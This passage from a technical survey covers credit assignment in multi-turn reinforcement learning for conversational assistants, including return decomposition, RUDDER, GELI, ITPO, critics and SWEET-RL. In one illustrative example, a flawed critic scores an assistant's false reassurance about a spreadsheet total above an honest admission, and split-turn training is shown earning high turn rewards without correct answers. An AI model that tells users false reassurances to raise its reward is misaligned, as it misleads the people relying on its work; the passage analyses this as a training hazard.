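| One search, GRPO: exact answers | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| Up to four turns, PPO: exact answers | 43.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| Sokoban, PPO: puzzles solved | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

Separate turn rewards did best each time, but by very different margins. The outcome-only score of 0% in the first row reflects a training failure in which the model stopped making successful searches, so it is a poor estimate of what outcome-only training can achieve. In the second row, which averages results over seven sets of questions, separate turn rewards beat outcome-only training by 1.5 percentage points, or 3.5% in relative terms. Wei and colleagues copied the merged-reward scores in that row from an earlier paper, so that comparison is less controlled.

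The results of the four-turn experiment also depended heavily on the turn rewards. A language model acting as judge gave 0.3 points for useful search results, added or deducted points for format, and deducted 0.1 for each search so far. Tripling the deduction for searches reduced the number of correct answers. The judge knew the correct answer to each question, which a judge of an ordinary chat usually wouldn't.

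Turn rewards can also draw training away from the outcome. Wei and colleagues split each conversation into separate one-turn training examples, each with its own reward. A model trained this way answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 44.7% when training kept the conversations whole. Models trained on split conversations often earned high turn rewards but gave few correct final answers.

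The multi-turn version of GRPO is also limited in practice by the number of rollouts it needs. It compares $G$ actions at every turn before the last, and each action branches again at the next turn, so a conversation of $K$ turns needs $G^{K-1}$ rollouts. With $G = 8$, two turns need 8 rollouts, four turns need 512, and six turns need 32,768. The method also requires every rollout in a group to have the same number of turns, which is unrealistic when users decide when to leave.

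Adding the two kinds of reward raises a question of scale. Suppose session advantages typically vary by 10 points and turn advantages by 0.5. If a developer adds them and then divides the total by its standard deviation, the turn advantages vary by only about 0.05 and hardly influence training. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, address this in a sales assistant by normalizing the two signals before adding them:

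$$\hat{A}_t = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A^{\text{turn}}_t - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A^{\text{session}}_t - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each signal within a training batch. Normalizing with them lets the weights determine the balance between the signals, regardless of their original scales. The turn rewards come from rules about repetition, length and tone. The session reward depends on whether the customer buys and whether the assistant follows the regulations, and every turn receives it in full, however far the turn is from the end of the session.

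The resulting assistant made a sale in 24.4% of conversations with simulated customers, compared with 22.9% for the version trained with GRPO. Repetition between turns fell from 15.3% to 2.7%. A language model judged the conversations.

Separate normalization explains only part of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues removed it and just added the rewards together, the sales rate fell from 24.44% to 24.13%, still well above GRPO's. The compliance score fell more clearly, from 66.7 to 64.1. In their tests, GDPO, another method that normalizes different rewards separately, had a higher compliance score of 68.5 but made sales in only 22.5% of conversations. The rest of the advantage over GRPO may come from other parts of the method, such as the separate outcome predictions it learns for turn and session rewards.

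The weight on a turn-level advantage can change an assistant's behaviour as well as its scores. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, found that mixing a group-level advantage with a turn-level one gave better overall results than either alone. *MICA* computes the turn-level advantage from rewards over the full dialogue, so giving it more weight increases the emphasis on long-term results. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the average conversation in one test grew from about 26.9 to 32.3 turns.

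## Splitting a session score into turn rewards

In their experiments, Wei and colleagues based the turn rewards on task-specific checks, such as whether a search result contained the answer. Most conversations with an assistant have no such checks, so the developer has only the transcripts and the session scores. In *return decomposition*, the developer tries to learn turn rewards from these alone, by looking for rewards that add up to each conversation's score. In the spreadsheet conversation, this would divide the penalty for the "Bad" rating among the six turns, ideally giving most of it to the faulty merge.

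### Fitting turn rewards to the total

The usual method trains a reward model $r_\theta(h_t, a_t)$, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It reads the conversation up to and including a reply, and outputs a number. Training minimizes the squared difference between the session score and the sum of these numbers, averaged over many conversations:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(h_t, a_t)\right)^2\right].$$

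Nobody labels the individual turns. The model scores each turn, and training changes $\theta$ to bring the sum of these scores closer to the user's score. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) analyses this approach mathematically. One of its motivating examples is a multi-stage user interface, where asking people to score each stage could make them impatient and more negative about the interface.

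The score from a single conversation doesn't determine how to split it among the turns. Suppose a user gives a three-turn conversation 6 out of 10. The turn rewards could be (2, 2, 2), (0, 6, 0) or (5, −4, 5). All three add up to 6, but the second gives turn 2 all the credit and the third penalizes it. The first two rewards can be any numbers, because setting $r_3 = 6 - r_1 - r_2$ always makes the total correct.

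Other conversations can settle the matter if the same kinds of turn appear in different combinations. Suppose there are only three kinds, a clarifying question ($q$), a script ($s$) and a chart ($c$), and each earns the same reward wherever it appears. One conversation contains one of each and scores 6. Another contains a question and two scripts and scores 7, and a third contains a script and two charts and also scores 7. This gives three equations:

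$$q + s + c = 6, \qquad q + 2s = 7, \qquad s + 2c = 7.$$

The only solution is $q = 1$, $s = 3$ and $c = 2$. But if every script came with exactly one chart, the developer could work out only the sum $s + c$ from the scores, however many conversations they collected.

Efroni and colleagues use the general version of this calculation. Each row of a matrix $D$ counts how often each kind of step occurs in one episode, and a vector $y$ lists the total scores. The estimated rewards are

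$$\hat{r} = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that keeps the solution stable when the data leave some rewards undetermined. Their bound on the error tightens for combinations of steps that the data cover well and stays loose for those the data never separate.

Replies almost never repeat word for word, so the reward model has to learn which ones are alike. It also has few scores to learn from. In one of the dialogue experiments below, it had to infer rewards for about 30,000 utterances from 500 session scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason. They warn that some solutions fit the totals well but are of little use for training.

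### When the score isn't a sum

The equations above assume that a turn's contribution doesn't depend on the other turns, but a repair is valuable only if there was an error to fix.

Take a two-turn task in which the first turn is either correct or faulty, and the second either leaves the result alone or rewrites it. The rewrite fixes a faulty result and does no harm to a correct one. The user gives a 1 if the final result is correct and a 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and a turn's reward depends only on its own type, the best fit is as follows:

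| Conversation | Actual score | Sum of fitted turn rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, left alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faulty, left alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| Faulty, then rewritten | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct, then rewritten | 1 | 1.25 |

In this fit, the reward for rewriting is always 0.5 higher than the reward for leaving the result alone, but the true benefit of rewriting is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An assistant trained on these rewards would learn to rewrite work that was already correct, and more data wouldn't change the fit.

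A reward model that reads the whole conversation avoids this problem, since it can reward the rewrite only when it follows an error. But this brings back the first problem, that endless different splits fit the scores. By the last turn, the history contains everything that happened, so the model can match every score by giving the last turn all of $R$ and the other turns nothing.

### Randomized return decomposition

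The least-squares method is expensive for long conversations, because each update requires a reward for every turn. *Randomized return decomposition* (RRD), the method Ren and colleagues propose, picks $K$ turns at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies the sum by $T/K$ to estimate the total. For a 160-turn conversation with $K = 32$, it scores 32 turns and multiplies their sum by 5. Training minimizes

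$$L_{\text{RRD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} r_\theta(h_t, a_t)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the random set of turns.

The sampling also changes which split the method prefers. Ren and colleagues prove that the RRD loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on differences between the turn rewards. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the penalty is

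$$\frac{T^2}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\text{Var}(r_1, \ldots, r_T).$$

In the three-turn example with $K = 2$, the penalty is 0 for the equal split (2, 2, 2), 18 for (0, 6, 0), and 40.5 for (5, −4, 5). For (0, 6, 0), two of the three possible pairs contain the 6, which scales up to 9, or 3 above the true score. The remaining pair gives 0, which is 6 below it. The average squared error is $(9 + 9 + 36)/3 = 18$.

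RRD therefore splits the score equally unless other conversations provide enough evidence against doing so. When $K = T$, the penalty disappears, leaving the ordinary least-squares loss. When $K = 1$, if conversations are equally long and the model is flexible enough, the reward that minimizes the loss for a reply is the average of $R/T$ over the conversations that contain it. If each reply occurs in only one conversation, as most real replies do, each conversation's score is split equally among its replies.

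The penalty can be large in long conversations. With 159 turns and $K = 32$, the penalty is about 635 times the variance of the turn rewards, so a standard deviation of only 0.3 points adds about 57 to the loss.

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots that had to learn to move, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. RRD generally learned faster and reached better results than earlier methods. It also did better in most tasks than a version without the variance penalty. But they calculated the final score by adding up the simulator's step rewards, and a user's rating may not be a sum of rewards for each turn.

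### Crediting changes in a predicted score

Another way to split a score is to predict it repeatedly during the conversation and credit each turn with the change in the prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method for games and other tasks with late rewards. Its predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The predictor serves much the same purpose as the critic in PPO.

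Let $g_t$ be the predicted score after turn $t$, with $g_0 = 0$. The turn rewards are

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1} \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R - g_{T-1}.$$

These rewards sum to $R$ because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the predictions after the first two turns of a three-turn conversation are 0.7 and 0.3 and the final score is 0, the rewards are +0.7, −0.4 and −0.3. The first reward includes the score the predictor would have predicted from the request alone, so training normally subtracts a baseline. The last reward includes any remaining prediction error.

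RUDDER adds the unpredicted remainder as an extra reward after the final step. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which applies the same idea to conversations, adds it to the last turn's reward, as in the formula above, so a user's sudden bad mood would reduce that reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also show what an ideal split looks like. Its average reward for a turn is the difference between consecutive $Q$ values, which equals

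$$Q(h_t, a_t) - Q(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = A(h_t, a_t) + \left[V(h_t) - Q(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right].$$

The first term on the right is the turn's advantage. The bracket is the effect of the preceding user message, which doesn't depend on the assistant's reply to it. With this split, a developer could compare replies by their own average rewards, without adding the rewards of later turns.

Approaching this ideal requires accurate predictions throughout the conversation. In the spreadsheet example, a predictor that detects the dropped rows might lower its estimate from 0.7 to 0.3 after turn 2, which would correctly give that turn a reward of −0.4. If it misses them, its estimate might stay at 0.7 until the user asks why the total is so low. The drop would then count against turn 5, in which the assistant found the mistake.

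A predictor can also ignore early causes because later states contain the same information, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away". In the spreadsheet conversation, it could predict the "Bad" rating from the complaint at the end without using turn 2. They address this by giving the predictor the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs don't repeat what earlier ones contributed. This works less well for text, because a user's complaint may describe the original mistake again.

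RUDDER performed best in artificial tasks designed around long delays. In one, only the first two of 20 moves affected the final score, and RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives as the delay grew. Its lead over PPO was smaller on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20, while RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and PPO on 23. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the redistributed rewards can include spurious signals.

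### GELI and the listener's face

The clearest tests of these methods on dialogue use recorded conversations between people. The CANDOR collection contains 1,656 video conversations, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during the conversation, on a scale up to 100. More than three-quarters of the ratings were 70 or higher.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, combined these ratings with evidence from the listener's face. Their method, GELI, trains a reward model on two objectives at once:

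$$L_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda L_{\text{RRD}} + (1 - \lambda)L_{\text{face}}.$$

The first part is the RRD loss. For the second, an image classifier labels the listener's expression, and the target for the turn is 1 if the expression is positive and 0 otherwise. The reward model is based on BART, a small language model, and takes only the text as input. It therefore has to learn which remarks tend to produce positive expressions, and can later score replies without a camera.

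Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on 500 conversations and tested it on 50. They used PPO to train Meta's language model Llama-2 to write replies that earned high rewards. Crowd workers read conversation histories from CANDOR with replies from the different models, and marked all the replies that met each criterion.

Training Llama-2 with RRD alone made it worse. Workers would talk to the original model again in 28% of cases, but to the RRD-trained version in 11%. The share of replies that made sense fell from 80% to 69%. Training only on facial expressions had mixed results, and workers would talk to that version again in 26% of cases. For the version trained with GELI, the figure was 42%.

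The RRD rewards were nearly flat, with a variance of 0.023 compared with 0.078 for GELI. Lee and colleagues say the rewards often converged to the mean, as one would expect from the variance penalty. If most replies receive almost the same reward, PPO may train on small accidental differences.

### LLM-GELI and the language model's guess

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the statistical split with one generated by a language model. The method, LLM-GELI, gives OpenAI's o3-mini the full transcript and the listener's final score. The prompt includes instructions to find utterances that contributed positively or negatively, give each a positive, negative or zero value, make the values add up to the score, and pay attention to the listener's reactions.

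There are two versions. The text-only version provides just the transcript. The multimodal version adds written descriptions of the listener's behaviour during each utterance, covering features such as pitch, loudness, gaze, nodding and facial expression. In both versions, a BART reward model then learns to reproduce o3-mini's values from text alone:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_{\text{o3-mini}}(h_t, a_t) - r_\theta(h_t, a_t)\right)^2\right].$$

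This step, called distillation, produces a model that takes less compute to run and can score new replies before the conversation ends. The researchers used 360 conversations for training and 40 for testing, then trained Llama-2 with PPO as before.

They evaluated the reward models in two ways. *Global loss* is the mean squared difference between the session score and the sum of the turn rewards. *Local difference* is the average reward for turns that drew a positive facial expression, minus the average for the rest. The table also shows how often crowd workers would talk again to the Llama-2 model trained on those rewards:

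| Source of turn rewards | Global loss | Local difference | Would talk again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained Llama-2) | – | – | 16.3% |
| Mean score for every conversation | 245.5 | 0.000 | – |
| RRD, $K = 32$ or $160$ | 172.2 or 188.4 | 0.007 or 0.008 | 2.3% |
| GELI | 176.9 | 0.063 | 23.3% |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 25.0 | −0.001 | 20.0% |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 24.3 | 0.012 | 21.3% |

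Based on the square root of the global loss, text-only LLM-GELI's totals were typically about 5 points from the user's score, compared with 13 for RRD and 16 for predicting the mean. But its rewards did not distinguish the turns that listeners received well from the others, and the multimodal version did only slightly better. Session scores averaged nearly 80 and each speaker had about 80 turns, so the typical turn reward was about 1 point. A difference of 0.012 between the two groups of turns is roughly 1% of that.

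RRD predicted the scores better than the mean did, but the language model trained with it was again worse than the untrained model. In one example, a user said that websites paid for their opinions. The untrained model replied that it was good to have a platform for sharing thoughts. The RRD-trained model began with a stage direction about blinking nervously, then said, "Totally cool, I oh, uh, totally agree with you."

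Local difference doesn't reliably predict the results of training either. Text-only LLM-GELI had the lowest value in the table but still improved Llama-2 on this dataset. The measure relies on facial expressions, and people also smile out of politeness or in response to something said earlier. For GELI, it also partly measures whether the model learned the signal it was trained on.

The improvements also depended on the type of conversation. On SODA, which contains short artificial dialogues, 3.7% of workers would talk again to the text-only LLM-GELI model, compared with 5.3% for untrained Llama-2. That difference is well within the margin of error. On emotional-support conversations, willingness to talk again rose from 17% to 31% with the text-only version and 40% with the multimodal one, but the share of replies that made sense fell from 92% to 83% and 77%, respectively.

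Both GELI studies trained each model only once, because of limited computing resources. The margins of error in their human evaluations were calculated across different parts of the test data, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. The comparison of global losses may also use different test sets for different methods, because the figures for the older methods are identical to those in Lee and colleagues' paper, which used 500 training conversations and 50 test conversations.

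*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also warns that small changes to the prompt can substantially change the rewards. Since o3-mini is given the final score when it divides it, a low score may lead it to mark down turns it would otherwise have rated as harmless. Requiring the values to add up to the score can't correct this, because many different sets of values have the same total.

### What a correct total proves

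A low global loss on new conversations shows that the reward model can predict the session score from the text, but its turn rewards may still fail to separate good turns from bad ones. Suppose a model detects that two people are having a friendly conversation about their families, predicts a score of 80, and assigns one point to each of 80 turns. The total is right, but a tactless remark gets the same reward as a kind one. This could explain why text-only LLM-GELI had accurate totals but a local difference close to zero.

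Turn rewards can add up to the session score without containing any information about which turn helped. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a random split of this kind as a baseline. The baseline multiplies the session score by random shares that add up to 1, so the global loss is exactly zero.

Their own method, ITPO, learns a number $z_t$ for each turn by training a model to predict the session outcome from the sum of these numbers. A normalized version then converts the numbers into shares:

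$$r_t = R\,\frac{e^{z_t/\eta}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{z_u/\eta}}.$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. If three turns have $z$ values of 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 1$, they receive about 67%, 24% and 9% of the score. A very small $\eta$ gives almost all of the score to the first turn, and a very large one gives each turn a third.

Wang and colleagues report that ITPO gave better results than broadcasting or shares chosen by a language model in tutoring, document-writing and medical conversations with simulated users. But the shares in the normalized version are always positive, so with scores between 0 and 1, a harmful turn in a successful conversation still earns a positive reward. In a failed conversation with a score of 0, every turn gets 0. A turn's training signal can become negative only through a later comparison with other conversations.

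An exact total does provide one guarantee. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards leaves the best possible policies unchanged if the total for every sequence stays the same. Suppose training credits each turn with its own reward and all later ones. This sum is

$$\sum_{u=t}^{T} r_u = R - \sum_{u=1}^{t-1} r_u.$$

If each reward depends only on the conversation up to that point, the rewards on the right are fixed before the assistant writes turn $t$. Subtracting them acts like subtracting a baseline, so the average policy update is the same as with broadcasting. A poor split can make training slower or noisier, but it doesn't change what the assistant should learn.

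The guarantee doesn't cover the GELI experiments, where PPO trained on each reply using only that reply's reward. If the reward model gives a faulty merge +1 and its later repair −1, the total is unaffected, but training on separate replies encourages the merge and discourages the repair. Training this way requires each reward to reflect what that reply changed. To check that, a developer would have to try different replies at the same point in a conversation and compare how the conversations end.

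## Estimating how each turn changed the expected outcome

A developer can estimate each turn's advantage directly, $A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$, instead of dividing up a conversation's total score. One conversation isn't enough to determine $Q$ or $V$, so the developer has to predict or simulate them.

### From predictions to advantages

A *value function* is a learned estimate $\hat{V}(h)$ of the average final score from a given point in the conversation, and the *critic* is the model that computes it. To train the critic, a developer collects finished conversations from the current policy and minimizes

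$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \hat{V}(h_t)\right)^2\right]$$

over all their turns. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of $R$ among the conversations that reach $h_t$, which is $V(h_t)$.

The critic then predicts the score before a turn and again after the user has answered it. The difference is

$$\delta_t = \hat{V}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(h_t), \qquad \hat{V}(h_{T+1}) = R.$$

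If the predictions are exact, the average of $\delta_t$ over the answers the user might give equals the turn's advantage. In a single conversation, $\delta_t$ also includes the effect of the answer the user happened to give.

Real critics make errors, so PPO usually adds the later changes too, with shrinking weights. This is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). Without discounting, the formula is

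$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate depends entirely on the critic's next prediction, except at the last turn. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - \hat{V}(h_t)$, so the critic provides only a baseline for the real outcome.

Suppose a critic predicts 0.7 at the start of a three-turn conversation, 0.4 after the first exchange and 0.5 after the second, and the user finally gives a score of 0:

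| Turn | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.375 | −0.70 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Turn 2 slightly improved the expected outcome, perhaps by repairing part of the damage from turn 1, but it gets credit for this only if $\lambda$ is low. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise from everything that happened later but makes the estimate more sensitive to the critic's errors.

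### Critics for whole turns

PPO normally trains a critic to predict a value before each token a language model writes, so in a long conversation the final score has to influence predictions thousands of tokens earlier. ArCHer (2024) instead learned values for whole utterances and used them to guide a lower-level policy that chose the tokens, as described in *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Turn-PPO* (2025) similarly applies PPO with each complete reply as one decision. According to the paper, PPO works better when a training batch contains many different samples, whereas GRPO benefits from more rollouts of each one. This favours critics for deployment logs, where each request usually appears once. But the results are sensitive to the learning rate, which has to be higher for the critic than for the policy.

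VETTA's critic makes both kinds of prediction. It reads the history and the reply, and one output estimates the value before the turn while another estimates it before each token. GAE converts each series of predictions into advantages, which VETTA combines as

$$\hat{A}_{t,j} = \hat{A}^{\text{turn}}_t + \alpha\left(\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{t,j} - \text{mean}_j\,\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{t,j}\right),$$

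where $j$ numbers the tokens in turn $t$ and $\alpha$ is a weight. Subtracting the mean ensures that the token advantages only shift credit within a reply, and the turn advantage alone sets the reply's average. In one comparison on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 72.8% of purchases succeeded with this formula. Adding the token advantages without subtracting their mean lowered the rate to 55.0%.

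Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with VETTA succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO and 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, VETTA reached 76.0% and the best alternative reached 75.2%. The lead was larger in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with 84.9% for VETTA, 78.1% for Turn-PPO and 28.7% for GRPO when the reward came only at the end. The margins of error come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

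The critic could also be small. Keeping only 2 of its 28 layers cut the time spent on it by about 90% and gave a higher success rate than the full critic on both ALFWorld and WebShop. But these benchmarks have no users with unstated wishes or changing moods, and ordinary chats may be much harder for a small critic to predict.

### Why predictions change when bad news arrives

A critic whose only input is the transcript can't change its prediction until new evidence appears there, which may be long after a mistake.

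In a variation on the spreadsheet conversation, half of all users want only the customers who appear in both files, and the other half want every customer. Without information about which the user wants, the assistant almost always picks one of the two merges at random. 90% of conversations end in a good rating when the merge matches what the user wants, and 10% do when it doesn't.

The correct prediction is 0.5 before turn 2 and after either merge. It stays at 0.5 while the user, who hasn't checked the rows, asks for a chart and a tidier report. It drops to 0.1 when the user asks, after turn 4, why the total is so low. Turn 2 therefore has a $\delta$ of 0, and turn 4, in which the assistant only formatted the report, has a $\delta$ of −0.4.

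Over many conversations, this error averages out for turn 4. Other users get the merge they wanted, and the prediction rises to 0.9 when they confirm that the numbers look right, so formatting receives −0.4 about as often as +0.4. The zero for turn 2 is also correct on average, since neither merge was the better guess. The assistant should have asked which merge the user wanted. If 85% of conversations ended well after that question, an exact critic would give it an advantage of +0.35.

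The problem is more serious if the transcript does contain the mistake and the critic still predicts 0.7 after it, like the predictor that missed the dropped rows in the RUDDER example. Such a critic can also rank later replies wrongly. When the user asks about the total, the assistant can admit that rows are missing or claim that the total is right. The critic correctly predicts 0.4 after an admission, but it predicts 0.7 after a false reassurance because most of the reassurances in its training data were true. If users usually discover the truth later and only 20% then give a good rating, the admission is better than the reassurance by 0.2, but the critic rates it 0.3 lower.

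With $\lambda = 1$, the real outcomes would correct the order, because conversations with admissions would end better on average. With a low $\lambda$, they would do little to correct it. Methods that use the critic's prediction as the whole reward for a reply get no such correction until they collect new outcomes.

### Giving the critic hidden information

A critic could detect the wrong merge immediately if its input included $c$, the hidden information about what the user wanted. In the example with two kinds of user, the value before turn 2 is still 0.5, but $Q(h_2, a_2, c)$ is 0.1 after the wrong merge, so turn 2 now receives the penalty of −0.4.

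*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a critic for collaborative programming and web design. In the programming task, the assistant receives a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask questions and write it. A language model plays the user and answers from a reference solution that the assistant can't read. The assistant succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

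During training, the critic also receives the reference solution. It learns from pairs of finished conversations about the same task, one with a better outcome (+) and one with a worse outcome (−). Training minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(h_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(h_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two totals into a probability and $\beta$ is a scale. As in return decomposition, the data constrain only the totals. The reference solution helps the critic divide them sensibly, since it can check whether a question concerned a missing requirement.

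The trained critic then scores 16 candidate replies at each turn. A random reply from the higher-scoring half and another from the lower-scoring half form a pair for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the assistant to make the higher-scoring reply more likely. The assistant never receives the reference.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Functions passing all tests |
|---|---:|
| None | 22.4% |
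| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference, turn-level credit was worse than no turn-level credit. This is consistent with a transcript-only critic assigning credit to the wrong turns, but the experiment measured the assistant's success, not the accuracy of the credit assignments. SWEET-RL also depended on calculating a reply's advantage from the average log-probability of its tokens. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the average with a sum, the trained assistant wrote shorter and shorter replies and succeeded only 3.6% of the time. Training the critic also required a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO applied to whole conversations, and it overtook DPO only with more data.

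With unlimited data, hidden information of this kind wouldn't change what the assistant learns on average. The user's wishes are fixed before the conversation, and the assistant can't see them when it replies, so averaging $A(h_t, a_t, c)$ over the users who could have written the same history gives the ordinary advantage. In practice, the information helps because the critic can compare each reply with those wishes instead of inferring the reply's effect from thousands of outcomes.

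Deployed assistants rarely have anything like $c$. The user's wishes can't be observed directly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the desired product. A coding session may produce an accepted program that a critic could later use as a reference, but a conversation about a gift or a difficult letter usually produces nothing comparable.

### Using a learned Q-function as the reward

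Deployed assistants produce batches of finished conversations, each with one outcome. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) designed a training cycle around such batches in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes the same kind of cycle as Iterative GRPO. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on single replies, using a learned reward model.

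To start the cycle, the developer deploys the current policy and logs its conversations, then trains a model $\hat{Q}(h, a)$ to predict the outcome from a history and a reply. If the only reward comes at the end, the training target for turn $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$, the same discounted score that a broadcasting method might assign. But because $\hat{Q}$ is trained to predict this score, it learns an average over similar conversations instead of relying on one user's feedback.

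For each logged history, the policy then generates several new replies, which supply the alternatives that deployment logs lack. $\hat{Q}$ scores these replies without anyone continuing the conversation. If three replies score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, GRPO compares them with their mean, raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the last. The effect of earlier turns cancels because all three replies share the same history. The developer then deploys the improved policy and repeats the cycle.

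Jiang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from any starting point if its replies have at least as high an average $Q$ as the old policy's at every history. By this assumption, the expected outcome is no worse when the new policy writes only the first turn and the old policy writes the rest. The same argument applies when the new policy also writes the second turn, then the third, and so on. The assumption is about the exact $Q$, and the guarantee weakens as errors in the learned $Q$ grow.

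These errors are likely for replies unlike those in the logs. If a policy nearly always answers in the same way, its logs contain little information about alternatives for estimating $\hat{Q}$. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to vary characteristics such as tone, length and emoji use during data collection. However, $\hat{Q}$ should describe the policy being trained, so data from a deliberately varied policy require a more complicated correction.

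The false reassurance from the earlier example would also get too high a score. The next round of logs could include its consequences, but $\hat{Q}$ would learn from them only if it could distinguish false reassurances from true ones.

In six negotiation environments, the method outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives over several rounds. A second language model played the other party in each negotiation, so the experiments did not test the cycle on the real users it is meant for. The ICLR paper used conversations modelled on sales.

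### Implicit turn rewards

ITPO, the method of Wang and colleagues that converts turn numbers $z_t$ into shares of the session score, obtains those numbers from two copies of a language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns to assign higher probability to the replies in successful conversations. The number for a turn is

$$z_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

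If $\beta = 1$, $z_t$ is about 0.69 when the trained copy assigns a reply twice the probability that the fixed copy does, and about −0.69 when it assigns half. Training fits the sum of these numbers to the outcome, so the running total acts as an approximate $Q$, and each $z_t$ estimates how much its turn changed the predicted outcome.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant, using a larger model to simulate the user. In the tutoring task, the user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece. In the writing task, the BLEU score measured overlap with a target document. In the medical task, a judge scored the diagnosis and advice.

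| Method | Tutoring accuracy | Writing | Medical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO with a critic | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Broadcasting | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares from a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalized | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

All the methods except PPO compared conversations from the same request. The ordinary critic beat broadcasting only in the writing task. Wang and colleagues attribute its weakness to how hard it is to predict outcomes when users vary so much.

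Their headline 34% improvement over broadcasting in tutoring is in a score that also penalizes length. Accuracy rose by about 12% in relative terms, and the token count fell from 1,440 to 620.

To test where ITPO assigned credit, three people identified the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, which gave 64 choices. ITPO matched 47 of them, its normalized version matched 48, and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58. Random choices would match 16 on average. But the people judged the quality of each response, so the test doesn't show whether ITPO correctly measured each response's effect on the outcome.

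### Comparing two whole conversations

People may find it easier to say which of two conversations is better than to give either a score. Lang and colleagues define a $Q$-function for such judgements. Apart from a penalty for departing too far from a reference model, it is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{this conversation beats one by } \pi') \mid h_t, a_t\right].$$

The policy $\pi$ finishes the current conversation, and the comparison policy $\pi'$ conducts a separate one from the original request. If conversations that continue from a given reply beat the comparison conversations 60% of the time, and the average win rate across possible replies at that point is 55%, the reply has an advantage of +0.05.

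Since $\pi'$ starts from the beginning, its conversation may never reach the same situation. This is deliberate, because the best reply in a bad situation shouldn't make the whole conversation look good. Waiting until the end to judge also avoids penalizing replies that look bad in isolation, such as a seller's high opening price in a successful negotiation.

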